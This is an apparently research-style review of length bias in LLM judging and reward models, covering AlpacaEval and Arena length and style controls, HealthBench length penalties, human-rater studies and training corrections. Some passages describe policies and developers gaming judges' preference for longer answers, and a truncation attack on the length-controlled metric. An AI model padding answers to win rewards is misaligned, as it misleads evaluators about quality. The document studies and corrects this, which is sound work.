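| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
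| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

Before the length correction, one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself from 23% to 64%. The correction removed almost all of the difference between Mixtral's concise and detailed answers but left a 12-point gap for Claude 2.1. Claude's concise answers may have lost useful content, or the correction may have been too weak for that model.

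The leaderboard changed considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Snorkel's fine-tuned Mistral model, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Dubois and colleagues note that the models that fell most were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's preference for length.

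The corrected ranking also agreed better with the votes of human visitors to Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). This is good evidence that the AI judge had given length more weight than people do, but it doesn't show that people ignore length, because the Arena ranking still reflected the visitors' preference for longer answers.

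Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *From Lists to Emojis*. In a set of about 50,000 Arena votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, a difference of 20%. For GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239, a difference of 36%. The two sets contain different models and prompts, so the judges may account for only part of the gap between 20% and 36%.

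### Controlling human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, later applied the method to its own human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a Bradley-Terry regression with four added features: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The length feature is

(L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B)

rescaled so that its coefficient is comparable with the others. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. A 40-token answer is very different from a 20-token one, at 0.33 before rescaling, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02.

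The fitted coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than that of an equally strong model wins about 56% of the time. This advantage is small in a single vote, but it changed the order of many models because they were so close in strength.

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
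|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model stayed first under every version. Controlling for formatting changed Claude 3 Opus's rank much more than controlling for length did, even though the formatting coefficients are smaller, because a model's rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals'. When the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. The "formatting only" version therefore includes some of the effect of length.

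A newer leaderboard shows a large length effect among ordinary users. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers and asks which is better. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%, with ties making up much of the remainder. Controlling for length alone lowered the rank of the two models that gave the longest answers, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

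Scale AI's regression also includes loading time, and users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, or that some unmeasured feature of the slower answers may explain the result. Few people enjoy waiting, so the second explanation is worth taking seriously. An unmeasured feature could also explain the preference for longer answers, because a positive coefficient shows only that a feature is associated with winning when the other measured features are held equal.

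Arena has kept changing its list of features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added terms for two biases in votes from a new type of comparison, including a bias towards the answer on the left. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an outside tracker, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view for text in late October 2026.

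### Length penalties in laboratory reports

Laboratories have also begun to adjust benchmark scores that involve no pairwise votes. HealthBench awards points to answers about health for meeting rubric criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) introduces length-adjusted HealthBench scores. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length. It then deducted points in proportion to the number of characters above 2,000 and added points in proportion to the number below. The adjustment per 500 characters is 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 3.92 on a harder subset, but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, another version.

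Adjusting for length reverses some comparisons. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 51.5 on HealthBench with answers averaging 2,145 characters, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 50.9 with answers averaging 1,922. After the adjustment, GPT-5.5 Instant led by 51.4 to 50.6. Its lead over GPT-5.3 Instant, whose answers were even shorter, shrank from 3.0 points to 1.8.

Other developers have adopted OpenAI's formula. *InclusionMed* (2026), a medical benchmark project, uses it for HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a medical model whose answers on the hard subset averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjusted scores were 25.3 for KMed-31B and 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the adjustment, they would be roughly 42 and 39, so the adjustment moves KMed-31B from slightly ahead to 16 points behind.

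A correction this large depends heavily on the slope. OpenAI estimated the slope on its own models, but the deduction is the same for models that use the extra characters better or worse. The formula also assumes that the 4,000th character is worth as much as the 2,000th. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information.

### The assumption behind the number

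A length-controlled comparison estimates which answer would win if both were equally long. The result measures quality only if length affects raters solely by misleading them. Dubois and colleagues build in this assumption by treating length as an undesirable mediator, a step between a cause and its effect. The model affects the answer's length, which in turn affects the judge's choice. Their regression aims to estimate the model's effect on that choice, excluding the part that comes through length.

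Holding length equal removes an error if the extra words are pleasantries and repetition that raters mistake for care. It also removes part of the answer's quality if those words add useful detail, such as a warning that the dryer will set a wine stain permanently. In the worked example, length adds 0.24 to A's log-odds of winning. The better measure of A's quality is 57% if none of that increase reflects useful detail, 60% if half of it does, and 63% if all of it does. The same votes and fitted coefficients are compatible with all three.

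LMSYS gives an example where length and quality rise together. When an answer to a reasoning question works through the steps, it is longer and may also be more likely to be right. The regression measures only the length, so it counts some of the benefit of the reasoning as bias.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the opposite mistake with an attack. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which fairly reflected the quality of the shortened answers. But since nearly all the bad answers were short, a simple version of the regression attributed their losses to length and estimated that the model would win 25.9% of the time at equal length. Dubois and colleagues now penalise large length coefficients, so the regression attributes wins and losses to the model before length. This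 reduced the estimate to 12.2%. The regression can make the same error in ordinary data when a model's answers are short because they lack useful content.

### Matching pairs and setting the length

Researchers can also match pairs by keeping only comparisons in which the two answers are about equally long. Singhal and colleagues did this for reward scores by sorting answers into length buckets. Matching needs no formula for the effect of length, but it estimates which model wins only on prompts where both write about the same amount, and those prompts may be unusual. If model A normally writes 50% more than model B, the matched pairs will include disproportionately many simple questions that leave little to add. Matching also discards most of the data when two models differ greatly in length, and it would have left very little of the news summary data.

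Dubois and colleagues tried a cruder version that averages the model's win rate on prompts where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate on prompts where it wrote less. Its correlation with Arena was 0.95, slightly lower than the regression's. The truncation attack raised its win rate by 41 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, probably because a few good long answers then made up half the score. Another method divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Its correlation was 0.96 and the attack raised its score by only 3.6 points, but the result is no longer a true win rate, since the two models' figures need not add up to 100%.

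Asking every model for the same length changes the answers themselves, so raters can compare two real 100-word answers instead of relying on a prediction about answers that nobody wrote. The result estimates how good each model is at that length, including how well it chooses what to leave out and how closely it follows the instruction. It may not hold at other lengths, and it doesn't measure how well a model judges the length a question needs.

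OpenAI's verbosity settings allow a related experiment because they change how much the same model writes, which removes differences between models from the slope. The slope still includes the effect of any useful information the model adds when it writes more, so the penalty lowers scores for detail as well as verbosity.

Comparing an answer with an edited version of it comes closest to isolating length. Stiennon and colleagues had raters make small improvements to summaries, then asked other people to compare the versions. These people preferred the improved version 84% of the time overall, and 76% of the time when the edit had shortened the summary. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time overall, but only 63% of the time when it was shorter. People may slightly prefer longer summaries, and the reward model may have exaggerated that preference,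 although cutting a summary can also remove something a reader wants.

Chatbot answers are longer, and the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues described earlier found the opposite result for them. People mostly rejected the versions that GPT-4o had lengthened. In ordinary Arena votes, longer answers tend to win even after the regression controls for model strength. The experiment was small and used different raters, but if added words alone lose votes, the length coefficient in the Arena regression probably partly reflects a preference for detail.

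## Is raters' taste for detail legitimate?

Raters' taste for detail is legitimate for some questions and readers but not for others. Raters often choose a longer answer because it contains something useful that the shorter one lacks. But they also reward length when they can't tell whether the extra content is correct, and reading it is little trouble for them.

### What makes a preference legitimate

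A preference for a longer answer is legitimate if readers would still want the extra detail after using the answer and taking into account the time spent reading it. A tip that sounds useful may turn out to be wrong, and even a good tip takes time to read.

In the wine stain example, suppose people read 240 words a minute and value their time at $20 an hour. The 60 words about the dryer and the dried stain take 15 seconds to read, which costs about 8 cents. If those words have a 1% chance of saving a $30 shirt, they are worth 30 cents. The 50 words of sympathy and repetition cost about 7 cents and are worth almost nothing to most readers. The longer answer is still worth about 15 cents more than the shorter one, so a rater is right to choose it, even though a third of it should be cut.

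Researchers rarely measure directly whether raters' taste for detail is legitimate. That would require following readers until they have used the answer, but most studies record a judgment made right after reading.

Some of these judgments may not reflect any real preference. In PRISM, a public dataset, people from many countries rated several models' answers to prompts they had written themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave different scores to identical answers to the same prompt. It classifies 57% of them as "non-attitudes", meaning that the content gave the person no basis for a stable opinion, and another 32% as preferences formed on the spot. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common such ratings are. But a rater with no real view could easily choose based on a visible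 difference such as length.

Asking raters about verbosity may not help either. Under the annotation guide for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, raters place each answer on a scale from succinct to verbose, given the length the prompt calls for. A long answer counts as verbose whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so a high score doesn't show whether the extra words were worth reading.

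### What short answers leave out

Someone who reads only a short answer usually can't tell what is missing, but a rater who sees two answers side by side often can. The rater only has to recognise that the dryer warning matters, not come up with it. Writers often stop before they have covered everything useful, either to save time or out of habit.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested how much brevity can harm the reader, using 100 everyday decisions and five models that had saved notes about the user. In one case, the notes mention an attached garage, and the user asks where to put a generator out of the rain. A good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide, which the question doesn't mention. Cahyono then added a single note that the user prefers short, simple answers.

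With that note, all five models left out critical information more often. The share of answers missing at least one critical point rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. AI judges graded the answers against lists of critical points written by another model, so people might disagree with some of them. The test also covered models told to be brief, not people who write briefly, though both have to decide what to leave out.

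A rater who picks a long answer for its warning is right to value the warning, but a short answer with well-chosen details could have included it too. With the same note, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and still told the user to keep the machine at a distance.

### Information or sheer length?

If raters want information, they should prefer an answer that adds content but not one that only adds words. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, an early version of *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split an answer's quality into two parts. The first, desirability, covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, which rises with length. They measure it as conditional entropy,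 which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the question. They assume that a judge's view of quality reflects the sum of the two parts.

GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers in the main experiments. One set of experiments changed desirability while keeping length about the same. Answers prompted to include bias, contradictions, bad logic, offensive language or broad, unrelated details lost to GPT-4's ordinary answers, while those prompted for sound reasoning won more than half the time. An ordinary answer pasted three times also lost to the single copy. The other set changed the amount of information, and ordinary answers beat concise ones but lost to detailed ones.

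Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through information. The pasted answers show that GPT-4's judgments did not depend on word count alone. But almost any new text raises information mass, whether or not the reader needs it, so information mass is not the same as detail. For example, a paragraph on the history of winemaking would add information to the stain answer without helping the reader remove the stain.

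AdapAlpaca is a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark designed to compare answers of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The benchmark compares each tested answer with the reference in the same range. The ranges are wide, though, so it can still compare a 40-word answer with a 190-word one. Long references can also be weak, since a model that has to write 400 words about a simple question will probably pad its answer.

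They also asked 25 people who work in technology and know language models well to judge the same answers. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers won under three prompts. The "enhanced" prompt asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

| Prompt | Ordinary reference: people | Ordinary reference: GPT-4 | Length-matched reference: people | Length-matched reference: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
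| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 56.0% | 55.4% |

Human judges favored detail about as much as GPT-4 did. Moving from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate against the ordinary reference by 51 points with human judges and 50 with GPT-4. The human judges were also harsher than GPT-4 on the concise answers. This is some evidence that people reward length too, although these judges work with language models and may not judge as the public would.

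When length was matched, the detailed answers also kept most of their advantage with people, which suggests that people preferred them for more than their length. The enhanced answers lost almost 11 points, so more of their appeal may have come from length.

Hu and colleagues criticise the correction in length-controlled AlpacaEval because it gives concise answers a 35.2% win rate, when people preferred them only 10.8% of the time. That comparison is unfair because the correction estimates the win rate at equal length, while the human figure isn't adjusted for length. The corrected win rates differ from the length-matched human figures by 5 to 7 points on all three prompts.

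People and the AI judge can still disagree about individual answers. When an instruction asked only whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a long answer over a short one, but people chose the short one.

### Why raters may reward length they can't check

A rater can see at a glance which of two answers is longer, but has to look up whether heat really sets a wine stain. Hired raters also don't have to act on the advice. They are paid to read, so an extra paragraph is little or no burden to them, but every user who later receives a similar answer has to read it or search through it.

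Longer explanations can make people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), participants estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct. The questions were hard for non-specialists, and the models got only about 50% to 63% of them right. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones.

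Participants were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after none. Steyvers and colleagues then measured how often participants gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants saw one answer at a time, so the experiment doesn't directly show which they would have chosen in a comparison. But a rater who can't check either answer may well trust the longer one more.

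Research on summaries shows a similar problem. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had people score news summaries from 12 systems in three ways. In the first, raters saw only the summaries. In the second, they also saw the article and judged whether the summary covered its important points. In the third, they judged how closely the summary matched a reference summary that came with the article.

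| Correlation between systems' average scores and... | Summary only | With the article | Against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from raters who saw only the summary | – | 0.926 | −0.061 |
| Scores from raters who had the article | 0.926 | – | −0.247 |
| Summary length | 0.833 | 0.875 | −0.550 |

Raters who had never seen the article ranked the summarization systems almost exactly as raters who had, even though they couldn't know which points the article stressed or whether a summary was accurate. Both groups' scores closely followed summary length. Liu and colleagues warn that raters may be applying general tastes instead of judging how well a summary covers the article.

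The negative correlation in the last column is weaker evidence against long summaries because the references averaged only 55 words, fewer than any system's summaries. A longer summary was therefore bound to include more content that its reference lacked.

The longer summaries also covered more of the important content. Liu and colleagues split each reference summary into single facts and had people check which ones appeared in each system's summary. The system with the longest summaries averaged 78 words and included 44% of the facts, while the one with the shortest averaged 56 words and included 36%. Across the 12 systems, the published averages for length and share of facts included have a correlation of about 0.76. Raters who favoured longer summaries were therefore usually favouring more complete ones, even if they didn't notice the difference in completeness.

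Coverage doesn't fully explain what raters liked. In a smaller comparison, summaries from GPT-3 and from BART, an older system, both averaged 69.5 words. GPT-3's summaries included 27% of the reference facts and BART's included 37%, but raters who had read the article gave GPT-3's a higher average score, 3.76 out of 5 compared with 3.52. They gave the lowest score, 2.94, to the reference summaries, which developers use as demonstrations when training a summariser.

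Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found a much weaker link with length. They asked people to choose the summaries they would like to see while browsing the web. GPT-3 won clearly, and its summaries were on average nine words longer than those of its closest rival. But the difference in length between the two systems' summaries correlated only weakly with the difference in votes (0.17 for CNN articles and 0.02 for BBC articles). Goyal and colleagues thought that GPT-3's summaries contained about as much information as the others and were easier to read.

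These numbers make the two studies look more at odds than they are. Goyal and colleagues fixed the number of sentences, at three for CNN and one for the BBC, which left little variation in length. They also correlated votes on single articles, with three raters each, so chance differences between raters pulled the correlations towards zero. Liu and colleagues averaged each system's scores over 100 articles, which removes most of that noise. Length could have a small effect on each choice in both studies and still correlate strongly with the average scores of whole systems.

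The way developers collect judgments can also change how much raters like a dense answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had some people score answers one at a time and others compare the same answers in pairs. The two methods gave different results for 59% of the pairs. Usually one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and the methods picked opposite winners only 14% of the time. Different people used each method, and raters often disagree even when using the same one, so the method itself explains only part of the disagreement.

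In one of the paper's examples, raters who compared two answers side by side preferred the dense one and found the other dull. Raters who scored the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which denser answers score higher when rated alone, so the direction may vary. If side-by-side comparison makes a rich answer more attractive, it could mislead developers, because users normally see only one answer. Density is also different from length. Preferred and rejected answers in this study both averaged 49.5 words, so its raters had no overall preference for longer text.

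### Padding one answer and cutting another

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two kinds of pairs to separate a preference for length from a preference for content. For 50 expansion pairs, a model elaborated on short answers without adding new facts, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178. For 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut complete answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, so that the shorter versions lacked content.

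A judge who cares only about length would pick the longer answer in both kinds of pairs. One who cares only about content would pick the complete answer in the truncation pairs, but call the expansion pairs a tie or prefer the shorter version. A judge who notices neither would show no preference in either kind. The truncation pairs also identify a judge who likes short answers regardless of content, since that judge would choose the cut version.

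All five judges were AI models from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the share of expansion pairs in which each judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of +0.40 with no ties means the longer answer won 70% of the time. The middle column shows the result when Soumik asked the judge to reason step by step and score each answer on criteria such as accuracy, clarity and completeness.

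| Judge | Preference for the longer answer in expansion pairs, simple prompt | Same, with reasoning and criteria | Complete answer chosen in truncation pairs, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers even when the extra length added no facts. GPT-4o and Claude came closer to judging by content. Claude's score of −0.12 may not reflect a real preference for short answers, because it is a difference of only six pairs out of 50. With the longer prompt, all five judges favoured the longer version. Asking a judge to score completeness and depth may lead it to reward elaboration.

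The expansion pairs are an imperfect test of whether the judge rewards padding. In 16 of the 50, the expansion was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the unpadded one. An explanation can also help a reader without adding a fact, for example by spelling out a step. A positive score is therefore good evidence that the judge favors elaboration, but weaker evidence that it rewards useless words.

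Soumik did not have people judge the pairs. The closest human test is the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues described earlier, in which people chose the lengthened version of a chatbot's answer only 33.7% of the time. If there were no ties, that would be about −0.33 on Soumik's scale, a stronger preference for brevity than any of the five AI judges showed. The two tests used different answers, but both suggest that people's preference for long answers in ordinary comparisons comes partly from the content of those answers, and that elaboration sways many AI judges more than it sways people.

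### When a few words are enough

For some prompts, almost any added length is verbosity. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a set of 304 such prompts. It has 126 factual questions with very short answers, such as the capital of Australia, and 118 requests for a single line of code. The other 60 are empty or unclear messages, such as "help", where the best reply is a brief question about what the user needs.

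Each prompt has a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. The score for a model's answer is

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

where L is the answer's length in characters and B is the baseline's. If the baseline is "Canberra", the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 29 characters too many. The benchmark takes the median score in each of the three categories and averages the medians. Across 76 models, the median excess varied by about a factor of ten. Some models responded to an unclear message by guessing what the user wanted, and some surrounded a one-line command with headings and explanations.

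Measuring against a baseline for each prompt avoids treating every long answer as verbose. But Borisov and colleagues set the baselines by internal review, without testing them on users, and a beginner might want to know what a command does before running it. If the command deletes files, even an expert might welcome a warning, but the warning would count as excess. The score also doesn't account for accuracy, so a short wrong answer like "Sydney" would get a perfect zero. The benchmark measures what models write, so it doesn't show whether raters would wrongly choose the longer replies.

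### How readers use long answers

People can value a long answer without reading all of it. In one study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 participants asked AI systems about health. They often scanned the longer answers for relevant information, but when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. Scanning lets readers use a long answer without the effort of reading it all, provided they can find what they need.

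A long answer can also make participants miss something. One of the systems asked questions about the participant's situation, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. In an earlier study, where participants more often read the whole answer, nearly everyone answered the questions. The systems differed in other ways and the groups were small, but a question is easy to overlook in a long reply. A participant who praised a long answer for being thorough might have got better advice from a shorter one that prompted them to mention a symptom.

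Students may have more trouble with length, because they have to understand an explanation and not just find a fact in it. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), longer replies from an AI tutor were associated with less understanding and more renewed confusion in the student's next message. Concrete elaboration was associated with more understanding, even after the analysis accounted for length. This fits the distinction between detail and verbosity well, but the study was observational, and the tutor may have written more when a topic was difficult or a student was already struggling.

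Readers also differ in how much length they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings from 1,396 people. The participants were paid, but they wrote their own prompts, so they were closer to ordinary users than raters who judge answers to other people's questions. In an initial survey, they rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. The survey didn't cover length, formatting or some other features, yet these were at least as strongly related to the ratings as text measures designed to match the qualities it did cover.

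This could mean that length swayed people without their noticing, or that they used it as a rough sign of a helpful answer. Their written comments suggest that at least some had a real preference. Those who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more.

These differences were stable, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate them well. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's combined preferences improved them by 1.11 points. The answers were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. Someone who rewarded length in PRISM may have wanted a second paragraph but might still find a 400-word answer too long.

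## Can training remove the reward for length, and at what cost?

Training can remove most of a reward model's preference for longer answers, and several corrections have shortened a policy's answers without lowering their judged quality. But a reward model that ignores length can fail to recognize when the longer answer is better, and in one experiment a length penalty made a policy much less accurate. Developers can correct the comparison data, the design of the reward model, the scores of a finished reward model, or the training of the policy.

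### Adding comparisons that separate content from length

Singhal and colleagues tried to balance the data by discarding comparisons until longer answers won half of those left. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) adds comparisons instead. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B. GPT-4o-mini writes A′, which keeps A's meaning but matches B's length. If the reward model now scores B above A′, its original choice depended on length. Kim and colleagues make several such versions of each pair and treat the pair as length-biased if more than half of them reverse the choice.

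Each reversal produces two kinds of new training pair. In one, B beats A′. In the other, A beats A″, which is as long as A but has worse content, such as missing details or wrong facts. Together, the pairs teach the reward model the order A″ < A′ = A < B. Kim and colleagues started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won, found length bias in 47% of those they tested, and produced about 412,000 new training pairs.

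The method assumes that A can be shortened without losing content. In the wine stain example, the 150-word answer uses 60 words to cover the dryer and dried stains, and no 40-word version could include all of that and the basic steps. Kim and colleagues use a classifier to reject rewrites that change the meaning, but if it accepts a rewrite that has lost detail, training teaches the reward model to treat detail as worthless. The label "B beats A′" also comes from a reward model's scores, not from a person.

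On Chatbot Arena comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model scored that answer higher 25% of the time. After training on the new pairs, it did so 49% of the time. It no longer chose the longer answer by default, but it was still no better than guessing on these comparisons. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of paired answers, rose from 49% to 51% after the correction, but it had little accuracy to lose because it started near chance.

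The policy results are more impressive. A policy trained on the corrected reward wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained on the original, and raised the raw win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat from 28% to 33%. Raw win rates usually favour long answers, so this increase probably understates the gain in quality.

### Separating length inside the reward model

In 2023, *Loose lips sink ships* proposed sending length and quality to separate "experts" within the reward model. ODIN, a method from 2024, does something similar with two output layers, called heads:

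r(x, y) = q(x, y) + l(x, y)

The sum of the quality head q and the length head l has to predict the raters' choices. Extra terms in the training loss make l follow length as closely as possible and bring the correlation between q and length towards zero. Developers then discard l and train the policy on q alone. The length head is useful during training because it can account for the part of the raters' choices that length explains. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, for example, l can supply the 0.41-point lead that this rate implies, so q only has to account for why particular answers win or lose.

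A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line trend. The quality score could still rise with length up to 200 tokens and then fall. This matters because Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, find that the relation between reward and length is nonlinear. Lamparth and colleagues report that in Zhao and Cai's data, the relation flattens beyond about 100 tokens.

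Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, tried to teach the reward model when length matters. They first showed that ordinary reward models make little use of the prompt. When they replaced each prompt in a test set with an unrelated one, six reward models still chose the same answer in 85% to 90% of pairs, and their accuracy hardly changed. The longer answer was the right choice in 60% of the pairs, so a model could do fairly well without using the prompt.

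Their method adds comparisons in which the answer stays the same and the prompt changes. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training maximises

log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x₁, y⁺)) + log σ(r(x₂, y⁻) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x₁ is the prompt with a length limit that y⁺ breaks, and x₂ is the prompt with a limit that y⁻ meets. For example, if a rater chose the 150-word stain answer over the 40-word one, the 150-word answer should score higher for the plain question than for the same question with "answer in 50 words or less" added. The 40-word answer should score higher with that limit than without it.

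A reward of θ × length is the same on both sides of these comparisons, so it cancels. The reward model can fit them only by relating the answer's length to what the prompt asks for. But ordinary comparisons remain in the training data and can still raise θ. The equations therefore don't guarantee that the preference for length will disappear, so the evidence that the method works has to come from its results.

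Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, making the preferred answer longer in one version and shorter in the other, so always picking the longer answer would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored between 54% and 61%, ODIN between 56% and 68%, and their new method between 70% and 73%. They also trained a small Qwen policy on rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model. With the new method, the policy's answers were less than half as long as with the ordinary reward, and its win rate against the original Qwen model rose from 40% to 49%.

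### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model takes data and computing power, so some methods adjust its scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues score a large set of answers, fit a smooth curve f to the relation between score and length, and subtract it:

corrected score = r(x, y) − f(length)

The curve can fit a nonlinear bias. But the method assumes true quality does not depend on length. If longer answers in the set are better on average, f includes some of that quality, and the subtraction removes it.

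Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change the reward model's last layer instead. This layer computes the score as a weighted sum w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers by which the model represents an answer. They train an encoder to detect attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement) in h, using natural differences between answers as well as rewrites that change one attribute at a time. For each attribute, they find the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute changes, and reduce the weight that the score gives to that direction:

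w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With λ = 1, moving an answer's representation along C no longer affects its score. Liu and colleagues choose λ separately for each attribute, changing the scores as much as possible while keeping any loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons within a fixed limit. For each new dataset, they then use the answers and their scores to select the edits that matter most, without needing people's preferences.

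Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy from 53% to 61% on one benchmark, from 33% to 51% on another and from 67% to 74% on a third. In the first two benchmarks, the worse answer in each pair has the more attractive style. They are good tests of whether a preference for style has weakened, but they can't show whether the edited models now undervalue long answers that are better than the short ones.

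Policy training provides a better check. A Qwen policy's average answer grew from 274 words to 331 when trained with one of the original reward models, but only to 285 with the edited version. An AI judge rated the answers from the edited version slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. A Llama policy's answers averaged 318 words with the original reward and 291 with the edited one, with almost no difference in judged quality. Both policies were also less sycophantic with the edited reward.

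### Charging for length

The simplest correction during policy training subtracts a fixed number of points for each token. If the reward contains θ × length, a penalty of λ per token leaves (θ − λ) × length. For the WebGPT reward model, which gave roughly 0.6 points per 100 tokens, a penalty of the same size would cancel the average trend, but it would reduce the reward for a warning as much as for a pleasantry of the same length.

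R-DPO applies this idea to DPO. In tests by Cai and colleagues, it shortened the answers of two instruction-tuned models, but two base models gave longer answers with it than with ordinary DPO. One reason may be that R-DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and never scores the policy's new answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that changing the reward model is more effective. It reports that policies did better with reward models trained to rely less on length than with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

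### Averaging over tokens

Length normalisation divides a summed score by the number of tokens. SimPO, a 2024 alternative to DPO, uses the average log-probability of an answer as its reward:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens and β is a scaling constant. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference policy.

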